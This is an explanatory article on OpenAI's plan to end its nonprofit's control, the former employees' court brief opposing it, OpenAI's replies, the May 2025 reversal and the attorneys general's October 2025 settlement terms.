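# OpenAI's reply to its former employees' court brief and its May 2025 decision to keep nonprofit control

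## The restructuring plan, the former employees' brief and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit business under the control of the nonprofit's board, and in December 2024 it proposed to end that control. Twelve former employees asked a federal court in April 2025 to hear their objection. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", and on 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It is hard to establish why the company changed its plan, because state attorneys general, California nonprofits and Elon Musk were all putting pressure on it in the same months.

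### The nonprofit and its capped-profit business

The founders expected progress in AI to come more from researchers' ideas than from expensive machines, and a charity seemed to suit that kind of work. OpenAI (2024) recalled that the early laboratory had no products or revenue and relied on donations, including $137 million in cash.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". In the Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, meaning that its main obligation was to act in humanity's interest. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

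Donations could not pay for the computing power that the most advanced systems turned out to need. By 2019 OpenAI put the cost of building AGI at around $10 billion, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The subsidiary was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran the business as general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners, who supply the capital. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

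Besides the financial cap, the partnership had rules about who held power. The nonprofit's board controlled it, and all investors and employees signed agreements accepting that its obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. When the partnership later became a limited liability company, its operating agreement still put the duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete. Nonprofit control in these years therefore meant that the nonprofit had the power to manage the business and the right to put the mission ahead of investors' interests.

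### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to replace this arrangement. The for-profit would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of others the company affects, and a stated public benefit. OpenAI's stated benefit would be its mission. The PBC would issue ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for some of them at a valuation set by independent financial advisers.

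Under the plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own leadership and staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

The plan took away the nonprofit's power to manage the business. OpenAI did not specify how many votes the nonprofit's shares would carry, whether the nonprofit could appoint or remove the PBC's directors, or who would have the last word on safety. Reporters took the plan to mean that the nonprofit would lose control. *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform into for-profit*, a CNBC article carried by NBC San Diego, described the nonprofit as an entity that OpenAI would spin out. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* attributed to OpenAI itself the argument that it had to remove the nonprofit's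 controlling role to raise funds.

OpenAI said it needed to restructure to raise money, because investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In a court filing of 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that training GPT-4 had taken 67 times the computing power of GPT-3, which was released three years earlier. It said rivals could offer investors and recruits ordinary equity, while it could offer only an unfamiliar kind of profit interest. It added that investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that released them from some commitments, or let them take money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. Reuters reported that a $40 billion round depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025.

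This is a good argument for ordinary shares but a weaker one for ending nonprofit control, since a company can sell ordinary shares while a charity keeps the right to choose its directors. OpenAI adopted that combination in its May 2025 plan. The December post made one complaint about control itself, which was that the existing structure kept the board from giving direct weight to what investors wanted. People who valued that structure regarded this restriction as its purpose.

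### The former employees' brief

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and others in federal court in August 2024. He alleged that they had taken his donations on the promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and had then broken that promise in order to enrich themselves. He asked the court to stop the restructuring.

On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept an amicus brief in that case. An amicus brief is a filing by someone who is not a party, meant to help the judge, and it usually needs the judge's permission. Lessig represented twelve former OpenAI employees: Todor Markov, Rosemary Campbell, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Steven Adler, Richard Ngo, Gretchen Krueger, William Saunders, Neil Chowdhury, Jeffrey Wu, Girish Sastry and Carroll Wainwright. They had worked there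 at various times between 2018 and 2024. Most had worked in AI safety, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or policy, according to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*.

The former employees' central claim was that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to a change that took away its controlling role, as quoted by NBC San Diego. They objected to the nonprofit's own board agreeing to give up a power that it held for the public's benefit.

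The signatories used the Charter to show what the public would lose. Without nonprofit control, they wrote, OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them and betrayed the nonprofit* sets out their reasoning that shareholders would control the business and would lose money if it helped a rival to win. If OpenAI fell behind, the shareholders would want it to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety". OpenAI had itself acknowledged that helping another organisation could cost investors money. In 2019 it said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors", and a board can keep such a promise only if it can overrule the investors.

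However, nonprofit control alone does not guarantee that a board will honour the promise. Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The restructuring was complete by then, and OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the nonprofit has always controlled the for-profit.

The signatories also said that executives had repeatedly told staff the nonprofit's oversight was crucial to the company's strategy, and that many people joined because of it. According to The Decoder, some turned down offers from Google and from Anthropic, a rival AI company, because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep development ethical. Altman had also said publicly, in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity and not OpenAI's investors. This evidence bears more on whether OpenAI broke faith with its employees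 than on whether the law forbade the change, because a company may reorganise in ways that disappoint people it once recruited.

Markov added a three-page declaration about agreements in which departing employees promised never to criticise OpenAI, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. Altman told staff at a company meeting that he had not known of the clause, but the news site Vox later published leaked documents showing that he had signed off on it, as Futurism recounted. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees", and that he was probably lying about other matters too, including his commitment to the Charter. He called the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff while providing "no real check" on the company.

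The leaked documents strongly support the complaint about the agreements. Markov inferred the wider conclusion about the Charter from that episode. That conclusion is also in tension with the joint brief, whose signatories treated nonprofit control as a real safeguard. The two positions are compatible if the board had real power and failed to use it, but then keeping that power would have achieved less than the brief implied.

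Most headlines presented the twelve as supporters of Musk, and procedurally they were on his side. They opposed OpenAI and Microsoft's request that the judge dismiss his claims, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025). But their aim was narrower than his. Markov wrote on X that the nonprofit needed to keep control of the for-profit and that this had "nothing to do with Elon Musk", The Decoder reported. Two months earlier Musk had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, and a sale would have ended the control that the signatories wanted to preserve.

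### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI gave reporters a short statement the same day, and Goldman printed it in full. It began, "Our board has been very clear: Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere".

OpenAI's assurance that the nonprofit would survive did not address the former employees' argument, which was that the nonprofit would lose its controlling role. A nonprofit can lose control of a business and still exist for decades as a shareholder that funds schools and clinics. The board had proposed in December that the PBC would "run and control" the business, so OpenAI could keep its word about the nonprofit's survival and still do exactly what the signatories objected to.

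OpenAI most likely reused an answer it had prepared for Musk. In its court filing two days earlier, it had accused him of spreading the "false claim" that it planned to "convert" from a nonprofit into a for-profit enterprise. It argued that the nonprofit would continue and would be among the best-resourced in history. This was a fair correction of Musk's loose wording, which much of the press also used.

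The next clause, "our mission will remain the same", responds more directly to the brief. The December plan would have made the mission the PBC's stated public benefit, but the signatories were concerned about who could enforce it against shareholders. Under the capped-profit structure, the duty to the mission outranked profit, and a nonprofit board controlled the business and could enforce that duty. Directors of a PBC would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and OpenAI did not explain what would hold them to the mission once the nonprofit no longer ran the business.

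OpenAI then described the PBC as "the same structure as other AI labs", naming Anthropic and Musk's company xAI. This was accurate as a description of the legal form, which determines the interests directors must weigh but not who appoints and dismisses them. A founder, venture investors or a charity can hold that power. xAI was an especially odd precedent for reassuring people about a charitable mission. Five weeks later, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers cited xAI as a PBC that "does not have a charitable mission" to distinguish OpenAI from its competitors.

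The statement also said that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, as Markov did. This is weak evidence that they were being inconsistent or serving a competitor's interest. A person can work for a PBC such as Anthropic and still think that a charity should not hand over a business it controls. As for interest, Markov told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

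In fairness to OpenAI, its statement was a few lines for the press about a plan that was not yet final, and everything in it about the nonprofit's future was consistent with that plan. The nonprofit would have kept a large stake in a company that investors had just valued at $300 billion. OpenAI also had a real argument for the nonprofit giving up control in exchange for that stake. As Reuters summarised it, the stake would grow with the business and give the nonprofit deep resources for its mission. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the mission requires. A very rich foundation may do more than a board with a veto if the aim is to spread the benefits of AI, but grants for health care and education are no substitute for authority over the company if the aim is to make sure that it builds AGI safely. The signatories thought the mission required that authority. OpenAI did not address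 this view in the statement, and did not comment on Markov's allegations about Altman.

OpenAI discussed the brief again in a letter of 15 May 2025 to California's attorney general, which Obsolete later obtained and published. The letter responded to a petition from a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. By then OpenAI had decided to keep the nonprofit in control, so its lawyers could quote the brief in defence of the 2019 structure. They noted that the twelve former employees had called that structure "a crucial part" of the overall strategy and a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from the mission. The lawyers did not mention that the twelve had written those words to stop OpenAI from dismantling the safeguard.

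In the same letter they told the attorney general it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. The denial was correct on 15 May, but the petitioners had made the accusation on 9 April, when the December plan was still in place. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reasonably objects that their description of the plan was accurate at the time.

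### The judge's refusal

On 1 May 2025 the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, refused the former employees permission to file their brief. She explained in one sentence of a footnote that the brief contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" that she needed to resolve.

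The stage of the case explains the reasoning. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. Further facts from outsiders, however accurate, cannot change the answer. The former employees had mostly offered facts about what executives told them, why they joined and how the company treated people who left. In the same footnote, Gonzalez Rogers declined OpenAI's request to take formal notice of documents from Musk's earlier state lawsuit, because she did not find them helpful either.

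She therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had misled its staff, or on whether giving up control would violate the nonprofit's mission. She also did not bar the employees' evidence from the case for good, since either side could still call them as witnesses. At the trial in May 2026, which ended in a verdict for Altman's side, Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee who was very probably the Rosemary Campbell who had signed the brief. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she told the jury the company had become more commercial during her years there and had disbanded its AGI Readiness Team, on which she worked. Her testimony, unlike the brief, was open to cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers.

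In the spring of 2025, though, the refusal left the former employees with no standing in the case. No court had ruled on their argument when OpenAI announced four days later that the nonprofit would keep control.

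## What OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 and how much it changed

OpenAI (2025) set out the revised plan in four short points from Bret Taylor, the chair of its board, and a longer letter from Altman to employees. Much of this plan came from the December 2024 one. The for-profit limited liability company (LLC) would still become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, and investors would still receive ordinary stock. Unlike the December plan, the new one had the nonprofit control the PBC as well as own part of it. OpenAI did not define "control", and those who disagreed about whether it had really reversed course mostly disagreed about what that word meant.

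### The terms of the May 2025 plan

Taylor wrote that the nonprofit already oversaw and controlled OpenAI and would continue to. He described a PBC as a structure that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". This was a change from the LLC, whose operating agreement ranked the mission above profit, but Taylor mentioned the requirement to consider both only as a feature of the legal form.

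The nonprofit would also become a large shareholder. Altman wrote that independent financial advisers would support the size of the stake, and Taylor declined to give reporters a figure, according to O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. Taylor (2025) put the stake at more than $100 billion in September, in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, and at about $130 billion in October, once OpenAI had completed the restructuring, in *Built to benefit everyone*.

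Altman's letter explained the change to ordinary stock. The nonprofit would lose its right to everything above the cap, and each shareholder would keep the same fraction of the company's value however large it grew. A nonprofit with a quarter of the shares would probably do better than before if OpenAI became very successful by ordinary standards, but much worse if it earned the almost limitless profits the founders had designed the cap for.

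Altman argued that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is not a strong argument for removing it. If competition keeps profits ordinary, investors never reach the cap and lose little by accepting it. The cap matters most if one company does dominate, which is the situation it was meant for. OpenAI's earlier argument from simplicity was better.

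OpenAI said very little that day about how the nonprofit would exercise control. Taylor told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be the same as its own at first. Bloomberg reported that week that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could also dismiss them. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, asked whether the nonprofit would hold shares with extra votes. Without those votes, new investors could dilute its control along with its stake, and Altman was talking of eventually needing trillions of dollars. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, welcomed the announcement in the interview *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* (2025) but asked, "what's going to back that up?" Swift and Whitford (2025), in *OpenAI's nonprofit pivot is progress in eyes of regulators*,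 reported that the attorneys general also wanted much more detail before they approved anything.

The table compares the three arrangements. It includes the powers over directors that OpenAI confirmed on 15 May.

| | Capped-profit structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the business | The nonprofit's board, through a company it owns | The PBC | The PBC's directors, by default |
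| Who appoints the PBC's directors | No PBC | Not stated | The nonprofit alone |
| Who can dismiss them | No PBC | Not stated | The nonprofit, at any time |
| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance them | Directors balance them |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares; cap not mentioned | Ordinary shares; no cap |
| Final say on safety | The nonprofit's board | Not stated | Not stated |

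### OpenAI's case that control survived

Taylor told reporters the new arrangement was "extremely close" to the existing one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Altman told them raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", but that OpenAI did not want to be one. O'Brien and Beaty reported that he thought the plan was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise".

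The May plan was a real reversal of the December plan. Altman had wanted to make the company independent of the nonprofit's board, partly to reassure investors whom the board had alarmed by briefly removing him in November 2023. Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* concluded that this idea appeared to be dead. The December plan had given the nonprofit no stated power over the people running the PBC, while the May plan let it choose every director. With that power, the nonprofit could act if executives neglected the mission, whereas an ordinary minority shareholder could do little.

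Altman's remarks also undercut the fundraising argument that Reuters had attributed to OpenAI, since he now said the company could raise what it needed with the nonprofit in control.

Taylor's "extremely close", however, was a comparison with the structure OpenAI already had, and on that point the critics disagreed with him.

### The critics' case that control shrank

Not For Private Gain, a group of legal scholars, advocates and former OpenAI employees that had opposed the December plan, wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May. In this follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2025) listed six safeguards in the capped-profit structure:

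- the priority of the mission over profit
- a duty on OpenAI's leaders to advance the mission, which the attorneys general could enforce
- the cap on investors' profits
- a board with a majority of independent members
- the nonprofit's ownership of AGI, if OpenAI built it
- the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it

OpenAI had now openly dropped the cap, and the group considered the other five still at risk. By default, the PBC would not have to put the mission first or have an enforceable duty to advance it, and the nonprofit would not own AGI. OpenAI had not said what would happen to the independent majority or the Charter promise. The group acknowledged that the plan "might be a step in the right direction", but it mainly objected that the nonprofit would still be called the controller while losing most of the powers that went with that role.

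The argument begins with the LLC's operating agreement, which put the mission ahead of profit and had a manager company wholly owned by the nonprofit run the LLC. The nonprofit's board could therefore make or overrule any business decision, and it had a legal duty to use that power for the mission. The attorneys general could take the board to court if it failed in that duty, because they supervise charities.

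A PBC's own directors manage the business and must balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. The nonprofit could choose these directors without being able to tell them what to decide. Not For Private Gain cited a Delaware Supreme Court opinion describing shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect", because shareholders mostly elect directors and vote on fundamental transactions.

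The power to dismiss directors does not change their duties while they serve. If they released a profitable model that the nonprofit considered unsafe, the nonprofit could replace them, but their successors would have to weigh the same interests. Not For Private Gain argued that the successors "might be required to make the same choice", which is probably too strong. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), who had both signed the follow-up, wrote in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that Delaware law permits a PBC's board "to choose profit over purpose". A duty to balance should normally leave directors free to choose purpose over profit as well. A nonprofit that picked directors carefully could still get a company that put safety first, but the law would no longer require the directors to do so.

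Enforcement would weaken as well. The attorneys general could still supervise how the nonprofit used its power to appoint directors, but they could not challenge the PBC board's own decision to favour profit. Only significant shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting the public benefit, and Not For Private Gain identified no reported case of such a suit. The nonprofit would be a significant shareholder, so it could sue, but it would have little reason to sue directors it could dismiss.

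The nonprofit's power over the PBC's directors also depends on who holds it, because people who sit on both boards are supervising themselves. OpenAI's lawyers maintained that the nonprofit had emerged "stronger than ever" from the crisis of November 2023, with new independent directors. An anonymous former employee told Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, that most of the board were Altman loyalists. That is one person's opinion, but the overlap between the boards is documented. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the computer scientist Zico Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board.

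Lovely concluded that OpenAI had kept the appearance of nonprofit control but changed its substance, turning the nonprofit from an active manager into a shareholder that could hire and fire. The terms support this conclusion, but they do not prove his suspicion that OpenAI designed the plan to placate both critics and investors.

OpenAI did not have to give up the mission's priority to have a PBC. Delaware law lets a company add its own rules to its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates it. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI write the mission's priority there, and to require either broad powers for the nonprofit or an independent enforcer. OpenAI could have accepted such a rule and still issued ordinary shares, but in May it announced the shares without the rule. This is the best evidence for the critics' reading. According to Not For Private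 Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the October 2025 settlement restored the mission's priority only for safety and security decisions.

### The letter of 15 May

Three days after the follow-up, OpenAI's lawyers answered the nonprofit coalition's petition in a 13-page letter to California's attorney general. The letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), defined control much more fully. The nonprofit would have the "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for major decisions, including any change to the mission and any sale of the company.

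This answered the question about dismissals and gave the nonprofit firmer control than the critics had been able to assume, but it did not answer their point about duties. Dorff and Whitmer, who knew these terms when they wrote in June, called the consent rights necessary but "far from sufficient" to match the nonprofit's existing control over how OpenAI developed and released its technology.

The lawyers confirmed the critics' premise about directors' duties, writing that PBC directors "must balance three interests". Elsewhere in the letter they said that investment in the capped-profit company came "with profit always subordinated to the social mission", but they made no such promise about the PBC. Yet they told the attorney general that the PBC would come under the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". The nonprofit would control both, but it managed the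 LLC itself and would only choose the PBC's managers.

The lawyers wrote that many investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's unusual structure, and confirmed that the money it raised depended on "near-term structure changes". Lovely pointed out that Bloomberg had reported more demand than OpenAI could accept in its October 2024 round. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have turned some investors away while others declined to take part.

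Keeping control also helped OpenAI in the argument over price. The petitioners wanted a proper valuation of the charity's assets, and Musk's $97.4 billion bid suggested that the assets were worth a great deal. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham and said it was also irrelevant, because the restructuring involved "no change in control". On that view, the nonprofit was losing nothing that it should be paid for. If the critics were right that it was exchanging a strong form of control for a weaker one, the lawyers' argument meant it would not be paid for the difference.

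Much of the letter was about Musk. Lovely found his name in it almost twenty times, though it was meant as a reply to charities, foundations and labour leaders. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors had "sponsored a false narrative" for commercial reasons, and that the petitioners' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". The positions did overlap somewhat, since Musk and the petitioners both accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, and the petitioners had referred to his bid. But an argument isn't weaker because a competitor also makes it, and the lawyers offered no evidence that any competitor was involved in the petition.

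The lawyers' complaint that the petitioners misdescribed the plan is partly fair, even when judged against the December version that the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) referred to. The petitioners described a "conversion" to a for-profit entity, although the nonprofit itself would have remained a nonprofit. They also wrote that the new board would have "no accountability for the public interest", although PBC directors must give the public benefit some weight.

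The former employees' central claim, about the nonprofit's loss of control, was essentially right when they made it. Their phrase "any and all control" was arguably too strong, because shares usually carry votes and the Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit. But OpenAI had not publicly committed to such rights, and its lawyers wrote on the second page of the letter that the board "decided this month" to keep the nonprofit in control.

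### What the investors' reaction shows

The Japanese group SoftBank was leading OpenAI's $40 billion funding round. In its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank committed to invest $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December, with outside co-investors taking up to $10 billion of the total. The December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI did not complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 or, in some circumstances, early 2026. An economic waterfall is the set of rules for who receives a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit. The published condition therefore concerned arrangements such as the profit cap and did not mention nonprofit control.

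Journalists often described the condition more broadly. Oreskovic, for example, wrote that the deal had initially required OpenAI to become a fully for-profit corporation. The full contract may include terms that SoftBank did not publish, but under the published terms OpenAI could satisfy its largest new investor and still leave the nonprofit in control.

On 13 May SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told a press conference that "nothing has really changed", NBC DFW reported. Lovely cited the remark as a sign that the revised plan had not troubled investors. The remark is less dramatic in the transcript, SoftBank's *SFTBY Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2025). A reporter had asked whether OpenAI's retreat from its for-profit plan affected the investment. Goto replied, in an English rendering of his Japanese, that OpenAI had only announced a direction and that "at this moment" nothing had happened.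 He added that SoftBank had expected this direction and had invested in the business underneath the nonprofit.

Goto's answer shows that SoftBank did not regard nonprofit control, as OpenAI then described it, as a reason to withdraw. But an investor that mainly wanted new rules for dividing profits could accept the plan whether the nonprofit's remaining powers were strong or weak, so his answer does not show that they were weak. In Lovely's view, the directors' new duty to consider shareholders was probably another reason investors were comfortable. That is plausible, but Goto did not mention it. He also had good reason to sound calm, since he was presenting SoftBank's annual results and had just described a $15 billion bridge loan that partly financed the OpenAI investment.

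SoftBank did not speak for every investor. Altman had told reporters that investors were "happy to continue to fund us", but Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer until then, had not approved the restructuring. NBC DFW cited a Financial Times report that Microsoft was the key holdout while it and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership.

SoftBank's later conduct is better evidence than Goto's remark. It paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, according to TechInformed, two months after OpenAI completed the restructuring with the nonprofit still in control. So in May OpenAI kept the change that SoftBank had publicly made a condition of its investment, and dropped the plan to become independent of the nonprofit, which SoftBank had not publicly demanded.

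## The case that the attorneys general brought about the decision

SoftBank's published terms allowed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control but did not require it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had their own reasons to want the nonprofit to keep control, and they could go to court over it. OpenAI mentioned its talks with them when it announced the decision.

### Why two state officials could stop the plan

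A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors if they neglect its purpose. In the United States, that job falls largely to the attorney general, a state's chief law officer. OpenAI answered to two, Delaware's and California's, because it is a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in San Francisco.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". The nonprofit's directors owe them a duty to pursue the mission, and Jennings can sue directors who breach that duty. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities under a state law that also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which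 contains the terms he later agreed with OpenAI, cites this law as the source of his authority.

Bonta's authority was more open to dispute. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of a corporation's home state normally governs how its directors run it, which for OpenAI means Delaware law. The nonprofit coalition had argued in its petition that the doctrine did not apply. In their letter of 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers hinted that they disagreed, but they called the question "not profitably addressed in the current posture of productive cooperation" with the two offices. OpenAI therefore had a possible defence against California that it did not have against Delaware, and chose not to use it.

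The two officials' power came from their ability to sue. Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that either state could sue OpenAI if it found fault with the plan. When the reviews ended in October 2025, Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the restructuring.

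A lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI even if OpenAI eventually won, because the case could have lasted past the company's deadline. If OpenAI missed that deadline, SoftBank could cut its December payment by as much as $20 billion. Musk's lawsuit, filed in August 2024, was not due for trial until 2026.

The attorneys general also had a reason to care about control in particular. Their authority over the charity extended to the business only because the charity ran it. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against the December plan, said in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in November 2025, that separating the two would have "drastically reduced" the attorneys general's power over the company. The officials could have asked for a larger stake for the nonprofit if they had worried only about the price, but they needed the nonprofit to stay in charge so that they could keep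 supervising the company that was trying to build AGI.

### OpenAI's and the officials' accounts of the decision

Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. That was eleven weeks before OpenAI published the December plan and six months before the former employees submitted their brief. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described his investigation as lasting "a year and a half", which would put its start in about the spring of 2024. He also kept it separate from Musk's case, asking the judge to dismiss him after Musk named him in an amended complaint, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

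Delaware hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis. It hired the bank too late to have influenced the May decision, since Bloomberg Tax reported on 29 May that Attorney General Jennings was still planning to hire an investment bank.

On 5 May OpenAI said that it had decided "after hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue with" the two attorneys general's offices, as quoted by Lawfare. OpenAI placed the talks before the decision but did not quite say that they caused it. In October Taylor went further, writing that OpenAI had made "several changes as a result of those discussions", though he did not list them.

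According to the Delaware Department of Justice, OpenAI first proposed to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the business, then announced a different plan "after engagement and prompting by" Jennings and Bonta. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, which draws on an interview with Jennings, also attributes the change to the discussions.

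Altman also gave reporters a reason of principle. O'Brien and Beaty reported him saying that some investors liked the business but did not care about the mission, and that he was "happy not to have their money". But OpenAI had the same mission in December, when it proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Its principles alone cannot explain why it reversed itself a little over four months later, but pressure from officials reviewing the plan could.

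Taylor, who had chaired the board when it made the decision, testified on 11 May 2026 in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), he said that the new company "can attract a broad range of investment" and that the nonprofit's board still controlled it. His testimony explains why OpenAI wanted a PBC with ordinary shares, but not why the board gave up on making the company independent.

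Both sides had something to gain from crediting the talks. Jennings and Bonta are elected officials who could claim to have protected the public from a powerful company. OpenAI still needed them not to sue, so it had good reason to be gracious. Thanking them also let it avoid conceding anything to Musk or the former employees.

Even so, their accounts are good evidence that the officials influenced the decision. OpenAI could have presented the change as the board's own idea, but it volunteered on the first day that the two offices had been involved. Delaware later made the stronger claim in an official announcement, on the same day Taylor credited the talks with changing the company's plans.

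It is less certain how hard the officials pushed, because the talks were private. "Prompting" could mean anything from pointed questions to an ultimatum. Bonta's office said on 5 May only that the review was "an ongoing matter" and that conversations were continuing. After the settlement, Jennings told Delaware Public Media, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit", but she was talking about enforcing its terms. The officials may not have needed to make an explicit threat, since OpenAI's lawyers knew what the two offices could do.

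### The October 2025 settlement as evidence of leverage

The terms the officials obtained in October are a better guide to their bargaining power than either side's description of the talks. Some terms only confirmed what OpenAI had offered in May, such as the nonprofit's right to appoint and remove the PBC's directors, but others went well beyond that offer.

The biggest new concession concerned safety. The May plan left PBC directors to balance the mission against other interests, but the settlement requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. For example, they may not weigh investors' losses when deciding whether to delay a dangerous model. OpenAI had to write this rule into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where Not For Private Gain had asked in May for a broader version. OpenAI had little apparent commercial reason to volunteer such a rule, so this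 is the clearest sign that the attorneys general could move the company further than it wanted to go.

The settlement also protects the Safety and Security Committee, whose directors review how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It must remain a committee of the nonprofit's board, and the PBC must give it a contractual right to approve safety decisions. The committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every PBC board meeting but may not be a PBC director. Much of this preserved an existing power, as the California memorandum calls the approval right "consistent with current practice", but OpenAI had not promised to keep that power in its December plan.

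The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors through its Class N stock. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue more of these shares and, with limited exceptions, to create any other shares that can vote for directors. This largely settled the worry that new investors would dilute the nonprofit's control. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the nonprofit could sell its entire financial stake and still control the board.

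The concession on the Charter was weaker than it first appeared. Delaware announced that the PBC would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain recounted that a lawyer in Jennings's office called this "one of the key concessions". But the California text commits the PBC to "publish" the Charter, which it says describes those principles. Not For Private Gain noted that the Charter's promise to assist a safer rival would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI did not put it there. OpenAI has since dropped the promise, as Euronews reported.

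When OpenAI completed the restructuring, the nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. News reports in January 2025 had put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimated at 9–19% of the company. Jennings had made fair financial treatment of the nonprofit one of her three aims. But neither state included the stake in its list of commitments, so it is unclear how much of the increase the officials won.

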